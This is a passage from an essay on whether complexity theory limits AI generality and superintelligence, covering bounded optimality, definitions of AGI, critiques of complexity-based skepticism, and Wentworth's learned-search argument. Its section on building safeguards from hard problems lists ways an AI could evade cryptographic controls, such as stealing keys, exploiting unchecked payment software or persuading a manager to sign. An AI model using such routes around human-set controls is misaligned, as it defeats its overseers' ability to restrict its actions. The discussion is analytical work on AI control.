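where $L_M$ is the set of programs that can run on machine $M$, $E$ is now the chosen class of environments, $U$ scores the results, and $V$ is the expected score.

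They illustrated the idea with an automated mail sorter. Suppose letters reach the bins two seconds after a camera photographs them. One program reads an address in one second and is right 80% of the time, while another takes three seconds and is right 99% of the time. The slower program is useless because every letter reaches the bins before it finishes. On a machine twice as fast, the slower program takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

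Bounded optimality is always achievable, because it is defined as the best that any program can do on a given machine. This would be true even if the sorter's task were NP-hard. But the best program may still perform poorly. On a pocket calculator, for example, the bounded-optimal program for planning weddings might be unable to plan one.

It is also hard to know whether a program is the best, and a tiny change to the machine could make another program better. Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, on a machine $k$ times as fast, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine, for all sufficiently complex environments. The factor $k$ is fixed but can be any size. As with Levin's universal search, such a guarantee may be of little use if the constant is $2^{100}$, so a claim of this kind should state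 $k$.

### No efficient rival can exploit it

We can avoid having to find the best program by naming a class of rivals. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues did this in 2016 for a different task, assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. They called their approach logical induction.

"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities a system assigns to statements as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. The system publishes new prices every day, and traders respond to them. A trader exploits the system if the trader's possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The system is a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit it.

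For example, suppose the system has no time to calculate certain distant digits of π, and keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 50 cents. If about a tenth of these digits are 7s, a trader can keep selling shares in these statements forever, receiving 50 cents for each and paying out 10 cents on average. To avoid exploitation, the system must lower its prices towards 10 cents, even though it can't calculate the digits.

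Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists, but their algorithm is far too slow to use. Their guarantee concerns only the long run, so a system can assign absurd probabilities for the first billion time steps and still satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to beliefs, while general-purpose search has to produce plans.

The comparison with rivals carries over to search. We could require that no other program of at most a million bits, given the same ten minutes per job, solves more than 2% more of the jobs. Nobody can check every such program, but anyone who finds one that exceeds this margin has refuted the claim. Planning competitions already work much like this.

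### Learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, objected to measuring intelligence by skill alone, because developers can buy skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. In 2019 he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks. Leaving out his weights and averages, the central ratio is

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

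Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the system encountered in training. Someone who learns a card game from three hands therefore scores higher than a program that needs three million, even if they end up playing equally well. But Chollet's exact definitions use Kolmogorov complexity, which no computer can calculate in general, and his main formula doesn't include computing time, so a system that learned from one example after a century of calculation could score very well.

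In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) want to keep the emphasis on learning but drop the word "general". They propose aiming for AI that can learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure such AI by how fast it learns new tasks.

They criticise performance-based definitions because the list of tasks to test keeps growing. But their own definition is based on speed of learning, which also varies from task to task, so it needs a list or distribution of tasks too. They restrict it to tasks with "utility" but don't define that word.

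### Comparing systems with people

Many definitions of AGI use people as the standard rather than an abstract list of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues quote one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who require AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

People are practical to compare a system against, because a tester can hire some and give them the same jobs. Employers and governments also care whether a system can do what people do. But Majumdar points out that people differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" doesn't set a definite standard. For example, an adult can easily multiply thousand-digit numbers with a laptop but would do very badly with only a pencil. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a standard based only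 on people ignores valuable tasks that nobody can do.

A claim can easily avoid both difficulties by specifying the people, their tools and their time, and by using a different comparator for tasks beyond human ability. For example, we could test a claim such as "as good as a freight planner with five years' experience, the usual software and a day per job".

### Does general intelligence exist?

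LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued about this publicly in December 2025. LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", because people use the phrase to mean human intelligence, which is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both at length.

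LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people are bad at because they lack the memory to explore the many possible lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues develop the point using Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever. They argue that he is good only by human standards, since writing a program that plays much better is not particularly difficult.

Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he wrote that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that a general system of this kind can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the 747.

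Goldfeder and colleagues reply that, even if brains are approximately Turing machines, limited time, memory and attention mean they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. LeCun has illustrated this with a million yes-or-no signals entering the visual system. There are $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort the possible patterns into two groups, and a brain could learn almost none of them.

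That is true. But as with the functions in the no-free-lunch theorems, almost none of those ways has a description short enough for anyone to write down, so failing to learn them makes no practical difference. LeCun's argument refutes the claim that a system can handle all functions equally well, but Hassabis had not made that claim.

Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. Levin's universal search takes four lines to describe, and with unlimited time and memory it solves every solvable specification. If that is enough for generality, an old laptop with unlimited extra memory is as general as a brain. People differ from the laptop in how much they achieve within a lifetime, which the Turing machine argument leaves out.

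Much of the disagreement over chess is also about what time and tools people are allowed. People play badly compared with computers when they have only a brain and a clock, but as Goldfeder and colleagues themselves point out, they can produce better chess than Carlsen's if they have a computer and time to program it. Hassabis's examples of science and aircraft are stronger evidence for human generality, because they are hard to reconcile with the view that people adapt well only to the kinds of tasks they evolved for.

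Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists beat generalists. They write that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero. But this assumes that every task needs its own share. Raghavendra's algorithm uses one method for every constraint problem in a broad class. He proved that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no specialised polynomial-time method can guarantee a better approximation ratio unless P = NP. OpenAI has since proved the conjecture. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not a specialised planner, solved more planning problems than the competition winners. It also used far more computing power, so specialists may still do better when computing power is equal.

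Bylander's results on STRIPS give stronger support to the argument that there is no reason to expect planning across arbitrary environments to take little computation. A specialized process can avoid the worst cases by accepting only problems with a helpful structure. But a general process can look for structure in each problem it receives, as clause-learning solvers do, and gain some of the same advantage without restricting the problems in advance.

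### Can a computer learn any pattern in nature?

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) also made a bolder conjecture, that a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature". If he is right, a realistic environment is much easier than the worst case, at least when the problems come from nature.

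Hassabis's main example was protein folding. A typical protein could take around $10^{300}$ shapes, far too many to try, yet proteins in the body fold within milliseconds. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known structures, and in 2020 the system predicted new ones to within the width of an atom. Hassabis described the general method as doing a huge amount of computation in advance to learn a model, then using it to guide a fast search.

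Demis Hassabis gave a reason for the conjecture in July 2025, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). He said natural things have been through long processes of selection, which he sometimes calls "survival of the stablest". Evolution shaped living things, weathering shaped mountains, and the planets we see today are those whose orbits lasted. He thinks such processes leave a structure that a neural network can learn. He allowed that the conjecture might not cover artificial or abstract problems, such as factoring large numbers, and that chaotic systems might be difficult.

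If one-way functions exist, the conjecture fails without its exception for artificial problems. Someone could build a device that computes a function with a secret key, and no efficient learner could predict its outputs. The device is a physical object, so its outputs are literally a pattern in nature. Hassabis therefore needs to distinguish patterns that selection produced from patterns that engineers deliberately scrambled, but he has not done so precisely.

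Proteins are also a favourable example because evolution has removed most of the difficult ones, since an organism has little use for a protein that folds too slowly. This supports his explanation but gives us less reason to expect success with arbitrary chains of amino acids. In some simplified models, finding the lowest-energy shape for an arbitrary chain is NP-hard.

Hassabis suggested that such work might have implications for P = NP. But the conjecture could be true even if P and NP differ, because nature might never produce the hard cases. Karp and Lipton's theorem gives a reason to doubt that any amount of advance computation could yield a compact solver for every SAT formula, but that reason doesn't apply to the proteins in living cells.

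The conjecture is hard to test because it sets no limit on data or computation, and if one algorithm fails to learn a pattern, a better one might succeed. Hassabis sounded more cautious in a 2026 interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, where he said a classical system could "maybe" simulate or learn most natural systems. A version that covered one class of systems and specified a required accuracy and a limit on data and computation would make a good research hypothesis.

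### One planner under three definitions

LAMA, one of the planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test, is domain-independent. It accepts any problem in the standard planning language, whether about blocks, rovers or parcels, and creates its own heuristics. It therefore seems a good example of general-purpose search, but whether it counts as general depends on the definition.

Under Majumdar's measure of expected performance, which system scores higher depends on the distribution of problems. If a solved problem scores 1 and an unsolved one scores 0, LAMA averages 57% over the eight domains and Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 68%. On the rover problems alone, LAMA averages 76% and Gemini 36%. The time budget matters too, since LAMA had 30 minutes per problem in that test and might do worse with one minute. If we tolerate failure on only 5% of problems, both systems have a tail score of 0, both over all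 eight domains and on the rovers alone. LAMA also fails Majumdar's full definition whatever the distribution, because it gains nothing from earlier problems.

LAMA is not bounded-optimal for a class that includes many of Bohnet and colleagues' Blocksworld problems. It failed on the larger ones, although a simple recipe solves them when no tower holds more than one wanted block. A program that checked for this case, applied the recipe, and otherwise ran LAMA would do better on the same machine. We could also add recipes for other familiar domains. Bounded optimality therefore favours a collection of specialised recipes if the class is narrow. A general method is better only when the class contains too many kinds of problem for the recipes to fit in memory.

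LAMA does badly under Chollet's definition. It can solve problems in an unfamiliar domain without practice, but this ability comes entirely from its programmers and the description of the domain. It doesn't improve, even after a thousand problems. That would be a serious fault in a learner, but Wentworth deliberately separated planning from building a model of the world. A process could meet his definition of general-purpose search and still have almost no intelligence in Chollet's sense.

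### What a well-formed claim names

A claim of generality has to name six things before a test could refute it. The table gives an example for a planner in a shipping office.

| What to name | Example |
|---|---|
| Class of problems | Delivery, storage and staffing problems with up to 500 parcels |
| Distribution | A random sample of next year's jobs, with results for each kind of job |
| Budget | Ten minutes on one processor core, with 8 gigabytes of memory and no outside help |
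| Standard of success | A valid plan that costs at most 5% more than the best known plan, for at least 95% of jobs |
| Comparator | The office's own planners, with their usual software and a day per job |
| Recognition of failures | A wrong plan, presented as correct, on at most one job in 1,000 |

The first row determines how general the claim is. This planner could pass and still be useless for weddings, so a broader claim would require adding weddings to the class and testing the planner on them. The separate results in the second row prevent success on easy deliveries from hiding failures on staffing.

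The last row is easy to overlook because a success rate doesn't show what happens in the other cases. Majumdar requires a system's stated confidence to match how often it succeeds, although he argues that no general procedure can certify that a system meets all of his axioms. Matching confidence to success is not enough on its own. If Gemini had reported 68% confidence on every planning problem, its confidence would have matched its success rate, but users couldn't have used it to tell which 115 plans to reject.

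If checking is quick, the system can check its own plans and return only those that pass. The user never mistakes a bad plan for a good one, but still can't tell from a failed search whether a solution exists. If checking is slow, or the specification leaves out something important, the system needs another way to detect its mistakes. When a planner fails on 5% of jobs and reports every failure, the staff have to plan only five jobs in 100 themselves, but if it fails equally often without warning, they have to check all 100 plans.

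## Do the limits rule out very capable AI?

Anyone who claims that complexity theory will keep AI from far surpassing people has to specify which problems they mean, how much computation is allowed, and whom the AI is being compared with. The same is true of anyone who claims that a system is general. The best-known versions of the complexity argument leave out most of these details, and they look much weaker once we add them.

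### Naam, Myhrvold and Walsh

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued that no AI could quickly redesign itself into something vastly more intelligent than people, because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example was simulating molecules, which is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s. Even the fastest and least accurate methods take time that grows with the square of the problem's size.

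Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, made a similar argument about jobs. Theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so he thought that people who work at the edge of such problems "need never fear for lack of work". The essayist Gwern quotes both men at length.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued that even exponential improvements cannot overcome computational complexity, and that no improvement makes an undecidable problem decidable. He accepted that many of these results concern the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics. But he wrote that heuristics also have limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem, even approximately. The PCP theorem supports his claim about approximation, at least in the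 worst case.

Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, and argued only that its intelligence would not then grow exponentially.

### The arithmetic of self-improvement

Naam argued that if the difficulty of designing intelligence grows with the square of the problem's size, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. The figure seems to come from $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. But the team, with an intelligence of 1, built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so an AI that can do twice the team's work should be able to build one with an intelligence of $2 \times 1.41$, or 2.83, which is higher than its own. Gwern objects more simply that the AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent.

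Naam later published a reader's graphs, in which almost any difficulty that rises faster than intelligence makes growth level off. We can reproduce the effect. Suppose that reaching intelligence $I$ takes $I^2$ units of work, and that a designer with intelligence $I$ can do $4I$ units. Each generation then has an intelligence of

$$I_{\text{next}} = \sqrt{4I}.$$

Starting from 1, the sequence goes 2, 2.83, 3.36 and so on, approaching 4. But the limit depends on the hardware, which the graphs hold fixed. With ten times as much hardware, each designer does $40I$ units of work and the sequence approaches 40. So growth could level off far above human ability, and Gwern argues that this is what matters.

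In a similar example from Walsh, each generation improves by half as much as the last, so the total never exceeds double the starting point. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied that some shrinking improvements add up without limit, as in $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \dots$. He is right, but that sum takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. Nobody knows which formula, if any, describes AI research, and we can't find out from complexity theory, because "designing intelligence" isn't a problem with a defined input and a defined measure of size.

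### The argument in six premises

Gwern reconstructed the general argument so that he could test each part of it. Slightly shortened, his premises are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
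5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.

The conclusion that AI will have only small long-term effects follows from the premises, but Gwern considers each premise doubtful or false.

### Hard classes and ordinary tasks

The first two premises have some support. Planning, scheduling and proving theorems are all NP-hard or worse in general. Aaronson (2017) adds in *P ?= NP* that our experience makes such problems look easier than they are, because we don't try the searches we know are hopeless. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson also says that asking for the best possible solution often leads to the hard cases.

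But a problem's membership in a hard class depends on its worst cases, and solvers have handled industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables. Gwern adds that an agent can often change the problem instead of solving the original one. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but the company can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot always knows where it is. A self-driving car can measure distances with lasers, which would only distract a human driver.

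The critics' own examples weaken their case. Naam wrote that some important kinds of protein folding are exponentially difficult. That may be true of arbitrary chains, but AlphaFold can predict the structures of proteins found in nature to within the width of an atom. Myhrvold mentioned chess and Go as games that AI had already mastered. Gwern points out that these games, on boards of any size, are hard in the same technical sense as the mathematics that Myhrvold expected to stay out of AI's reach.

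A more careful version of Myhrvold's argument appears in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024). One premise is that we can accurately measure the difficulty of discovering proofs by classifying how hard it is to decide whether a given theory proves a given statement. For the theories mathematicians normally use, deciding this is as hard as solving the halting problem. If the premise is right, no computer will ever be good at discovering proofs in general.

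However, the classification covers every statement, including countless ones that nobody would ask about. It applies to human mathematicians too, yet they prove theorems all the time. Aaronson's explanation is that mathematics as people practise it is "an extremely hit-or-miss business". People have useful heuristics, some from evolution and some from earlier mathematicians, and they don't normally care about arbitrary questions.

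AI models now also solve some problems and fail on others. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the research problems it attempted in its October release. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old Paul Erdős problem about sets of numbers. ChatGPT came up with the main idea, and leading mathematicians verified it.

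Myhrvold was right that hard problems will never run out, but that doesn't mean people will be the ones working on them. Aaronson explains that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean it seems at least as hard for people as for computers. For example, people can't factor enormous numbers either. The theorems would protect human jobs only if people were exempt from them, and we have no evidence that they are.

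### How much further the best agent gets

The third premise is true of some methods and false of others. Suppose an agent has 13 days on the machine in our first table, which is enough for about $2^{50}$ steps. The table below shows the largest input it can handle with each of three methods, and the largest it could handle on faster hardware.

| Steps needed | Now | With 1,000 times the speed | With a trillion times the speed |
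|---|---|---|---|
| $2^n$ | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| $2^{n/2}$ | 100 | 120 | 180 |
| $n^3$ | about 100,000 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |

A thousandfold gain in computing power adds only about 10 to the solvable size in the first row but multiplies it by 10 in the last. The premise holds if every agent must use a $2^n$ method. It doesn't hold for Naam's own example of chemistry, because with a method that takes $N^2$ steps, a trillion times as much computing power allows simulations a million times as large.

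Better methods can matter much more than better hardware. Splitting the numbers into two halves moves Subset Sum from the first row to the second. The same gain from hardware would require a machine about a quadrillion times as fast. For Max-Cut, Goemans and Williamson raised the guarantee from 50% to about 87.8% with a new idea. Their result suggests that Yampolskiy was wrong to claim in an earlier paper that better solutions to such problems would come only from more hardware, and not from higher intelligence.

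The third premise is strongest for problems where no method is much better than guessing. Inverting a good hash function seems to be one. A machine a trillion times as fast could guess 40 more bits in the same time, which is little help when there are 256.

### What a small advantage is worth

Even if an AI were only slightly better at a task, the reward could be much greater. Gwern compared Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, with the chess program Komodo, which had a rating of 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score per game of

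$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(2882-3358)/400}} \approx 0.94.$$

If we treat this as a 94% chance of winning each game, with no draws and no effect of one game on the next, we can work out the chance of winning a five-game match. Komodo needs three wins, and it can lose none, one or two games along the way:

$$0.94^3\left(1 + 3 \times 0.06 + 6 \times 0.06^2\right) \approx 0.998.$$

Carlsen would win only about one match in 500. In reality, top players draw many of their games. If Komodo won 88% of the games and drew the rest, its expected score would be the same but it would never lose a match.

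A 94% score is a large advantage, but smaller ones also grow with repetition. A player who wins 55% of games wins 59% of five-game matches, 84% of 101-game matches and 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. The effect depends on the loser of the match getting nothing. If the players received a dollar for each game they won, the better one would earn only 55% of the money however long they played.

Premise 4 also holds for tasks that people or existing software already do almost perfectly. Helsgaun's tour of 1.9 million cities is within 0.05% of the shortest, so no intelligence could shorten it by more than that. Yampolskiy mentions draughts, which researchers have solved, so a superhuman player could do no better than a program that already plays perfectly.

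Premise 5 leaves out how advantages compound. A fortune that grows by 6% a year instead of 5% is about 60% larger after 50 years. Small differences in reliability also add up over long plans, where one mistake can ruin everything. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step plan 37% of the time, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. But rivals can copy a good method, so an early lead doesn't always last.

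As for premise 6, Gwern points out that software is easy to copy. Producing a human Go champion takes millions of children who try the game and at least 15 years of training, but anyone with DeepMind's Go program AlphaZero can immediately run it on another computer. A thousand copies working on a single $2^n$ problem could handle only about ten more items than one copy, as in the table, but they could plan a thousand separate delivery rounds in the time one copy needs for one.

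### Better heuristics than ours

Aaronson's reply in *P ?= NP* avoids most of these details. To defeat humanity, he writes, machines would only need better heuristics than the imperfect ones people got from a billion years of evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. P = NP wouldn't guarantee such machines either. A fast algorithm for NP problems would help only with work that a program can quickly check, and nobody has a program that recognises a great symphony.

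The limits would rule out very capable AI only if human heuristics were already close to the best possible, which the theorems don't show. They compare growth rates, and two agents can face the same growth rate even if one is a million times faster or has a much better method.

Yampolskiy answered Walsh in a similar way. He wrote that undecidable problems will stay undecidable, but a superintelligence doesn't have to solve them, and there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. He also suggested that quantum computers, or stranger machines that nobody has invented yet, could avoid most of the limits. This suggestion is much less convincing, because nobody knows how to solve NP-complete problems efficiently on a quantum computer. Aaronson has also proposed that physicists might one day treat the intractability of these problems as a constraint on new theories, like the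 impossibility of sending signals faster than light.

### Is it intractable to build such an AI?

Another argument is that a very capable program could exist but nobody could find it. Aaronson credits the mathematician Gil Kalai with pointing out this possibility. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved this for AI with human-like behaviour.

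They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Ingenia has to find a program $A$, of at most $K$ bits, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. A program that picked behaviours at random would succeed at a rate $c$, the share of possible behaviours that are human-like. If $p$ is the success rate of $A$, the requirement is

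$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n).$$

The margin $\epsilon(n)$ depends on the length $n$ of the situation descriptions, and it can be as small as 1 divided by a fixed power of $n$. For example, if 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, $n$ is 100 and $\epsilon(n)$ is $1/n^2$, then picking at random gives a human-like behaviour 5% of the time, and the program needs to do so only 5.01% of the time.

The proof that no efficient method can do this runs as follows:

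1. Take a problem that Hirahara showed to be intractable. We receive inputs with yes-or-no labels, and a promise that either some efficient program of at most $k$ bits predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to work out which is true.
2. Suppose that Ingenia has an efficient learning method. Run it on the labelled inputs, treating each input as a situation and each label as a behaviour.
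3. Test the resulting program on new inputs, and repeat the whole process several times. If any of the programs clearly beats chance, a small program can predict the labels. If none does, almost certainly no small program can.
4. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so no such method exists.

Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on an unproved assumption, that efficient randomised algorithms can't solve every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys".

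Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the second step. Ingenia's method only has to learn human behaviour, but the proof runs it on arbitrary labels that have nothing to do with people. The proof shows only that no efficient method can learn every distribution that an efficient process can generate, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

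To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs, although they have classified them well since 2012. It would even show that computers can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Similarly, the NP-completeness of SAT doesn't make it hard to colour our map of four countries.

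Someone could repair the proof by showing that human behaviour includes something unlearnable. For instance, people can follow almost any algorithm with pen and paper, including one that encrypts messages. Guerzhoy replies that if the training data include the written steps, the algorithm may be easy to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could predict the messages, but that has no interesting implications for building AI. He doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and the question remains open.

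Language models are also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Van Rooij and colleagues write that existing systems fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard, yet language models predict the next word in human writing far better than chance. Their theorem is also about imitating people, and a chess program doesn't have to play like a person to win. Even a sound proof that human-like AI is infeasible would therefore not rule out AI that is better than people at most tasks.

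### The problem of evolution

Anyone who argues that building intelligence is intractable has to explain how evolution produced it. Guerzhoy (2026) argues in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that if physical processes can't feasibly produce beings that use language unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds P = NP more plausible than such a coincidence. A simpler conclusion than either is that producing such beings is tractable.

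An earlier forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, accepts the coincidence, arguing that in an infinite universe even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and only the beings it produces are there to wonder about it. The post speculates that the mind has an easy part, which evolution could improve step by step, and a hard part, which appeared by luck. Engineers would then have to copy the hard part from the brain.

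The author's reason for expecting the problem to be so hard is that general intelligence looks like a "magic wand" that solves all other problems, much as a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would. The post measures the difficulty by the smallest value of

$$\ell + \log_2 t$$

over all programs that print the AI's code, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits and $t$ is its running time. This is closely related to Levin's universal search, which takes at most $2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps. If the value is large, universal search will not find the AI.

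However, engineers train models on enormous amounts of human writing, and a program that receives this writing as input could be much shorter than one that has to produce the AI's code unaided. A reader also warned against confusing growth rates with practical difficulty. The author agreed that human-level AI might be feasible even if the general problem takes exponential time, and described the argument as "handwaving".

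Kurt Gödel had a similar doubt about evolution, and in a 1972 letter he predicted a theorem showing that the laws of physics were as unlikely to form a human body in geological time as air was to separate by chance into its components. Aaronson sees no reason to agree. In simulations, evolution often finds good solutions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of variables. He adds that complexity theorists are nowhere near able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a brain to evolve.

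### Building safeguards from hard problems

The limits are most likely to stop a very capable AI in cryptography. Heuristics often solve NP-hard problems in practice, but Aaronson points out that cryptography is about creating problems where they don't work. If one-way functions exist and a system uses them properly, an AI that has only the encrypted message can't feasibly read it, however intelligent it is.

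Keith Adams, who was involved in starting Facebook's AI research lab, wants to use computational hardness to control AI. In an April 2026 essay for the investment firm Pebblebed, *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he complains that people who fear superintelligence rely on the word "intelligence", which nobody has defined well enough to prove anything about. Hardness has a definition that applies to every computer, so he proposes using hard problems as barriers around AI, much as cryptographers use them to protect data. Even without such barriers, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to constrain AI.

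Adams's proposal to build obstacles is the stronger half of his case. A company could, for example, require a manager's digital signature before its computers carry out any large payment. An AI without the manager's key would have to forge the signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is sound. Naturally occurring problems are much less reliable obstacles. Adams lists the travelling salesman problem among his examples, but a tour 0.05% longer than the shortest would be good enough for an AI that wanted to move goods around the world.

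The hardness that cryptography needs is still a conjecture, although Adams also calls complexity theory a matter of "settled theorems". Cryptography requires problems that are hard on average, which is a stronger condition than P ≠ NP. Conjectures of this kind can fail, as one did in 2022, when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys that was still a candidate for a US government standard.

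A more immediate difficulty is that an attacker can avoid solving the hard problem. Gwern's example is the US National Security Agency, whose methods Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The agency intercepted computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapped private cables, stole keys and exploited mistakes in software, so it had little need to break the mathematics behind the encryption. An AI could use some of the same methods, or persuade people to help it. In the payment example, it could steal the key, find a program that makes payments without checking signatures, or persuade the manager to sign.

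Adams admits he has no general way to turn cryptography into AI safety. His approach works best where people can specify exactly which action they want to prevent and can make it impossible without a key. Signing payments fits this description, but misleading a customer or giving a manager bad advice doesn't, because an AI can do either with ordinary sentences, without a key.

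## What do the limits mean for the argument that trained systems will search?

Barriers like digital signatures restrict what an AI can do, whatever its goals are. Another approach is to change the goals, and one simple proposal for doing so works only if the AI contains a search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth argued in 2022 that training tends to produce such a process:

1. Training favours compact solutions. It adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network does well. If a solution depends on only some of the parameters, the others can take any values. More settings of the network then implement that solution, so training is more likely to find it.
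2. Varied tasks reward generality. A network that faces many kinds of problem needs many abilities, and a few general methods take up less room than a large collection of special ones.
3. Search calls itself on subproblems, each with its own goal. One process that accepts all these goals is more compact than a separate process for each.
4. Training on varied tasks therefore tends to produce a retargetable search process.

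A hypothetical network with only 100 parameters, each with ten possible values, shows how much compactness could matter. A solution that fixes 40 of the parameters works in $10^{60}$ settings, while one that fixes 50 works in $10^{50}$. A random setting is therefore ten billion times as likely to implement the more compact solution.

The points about compactness and generality come from "Risks from Learned Optimization", a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The paper is about learned optimisers, which are trained systems that search for plans that score well on some objective. For example, a network that had to know the way between any two of 1,000 towns could memorise 999,000 routes, but storing a map and a method of searching it would take much less room. Wentworth added the point about subproblems, which is why he expects a search process that accepts many goals instead of one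 with a single goal built in.

*My decomposition of the alignment problem* reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that an AI is smaller than the world and keeps learning about it. When the AI discovers that something new would help it reach its goal, it has to be able to pursue it straight away. Almost anything might turn out to help, so the AI needs a search process that can already handle a wide range of goals.

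### Why the argument depends on heuristics

This argument doesn't require a process that solves every compactly specified problem, so NP-hardness doesn't refute it. But search is limited by the available computation. In a comment on Wentworth's earlier post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that a model that can do $10^{15}$ operations can't go through $10^{100}$ plans and choose the best. Shah thought it might compare ten plans, or a million, but that most of the work would be in coming up with those plans.

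An efficient search process therefore needs good heuristics. If each goal needed different heuristics, the network would have to store them all, and search would lose much of its advantage in compactness.

Wentworth's first answer was that a process can make its own heuristics, for example by problem relaxation. His second was that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal, because the same few constraints limit most of what we do in a given environment. Someone with a full calendar should start by finding a free hour, whether she is planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. That advice is less useful to someone with plenty of time, but it hardly depends on what the person wants to do. Likewise, straight-line distance to the destination helps a driver get to almost any town.

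These examples are convincing, but the goals within each one are very similar. The driver always wants to reach somewhere quickly. Suppose she instead wants the longest route to Seattle that never passes through the same town twice. The roads are the same, but straight-line distance to Seattle is now a poor guide, and finding such a route is NP-hard in general.

We can also choose a goal that defeats heuristics altogether, such as finding an input with a given 256-bit hash. A planner might relax this problem by requiring only the first 20 bits to match, which takes about a million guesses. But solving the relaxed problem doesn't help with the full one, because the other 236 bits are no closer to the target than before, and any change to the input scrambles all 256.

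The argument from useful subgoals has a gap, because an AI may have a good reason to pursue a subgoal, such as inverting hashes to recover stolen passwords, and still have no feasible way to search for a solution. Wentworth's claim holds best for goals limited by the same constraints as the goals the system has practised on.

### Does training favour short programs?

Ivan Vendrov disputed the premise about compactness in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the network's score. Vendrov mainly argued that short programs can take a great deal of computation to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program but is hopelessly slow.

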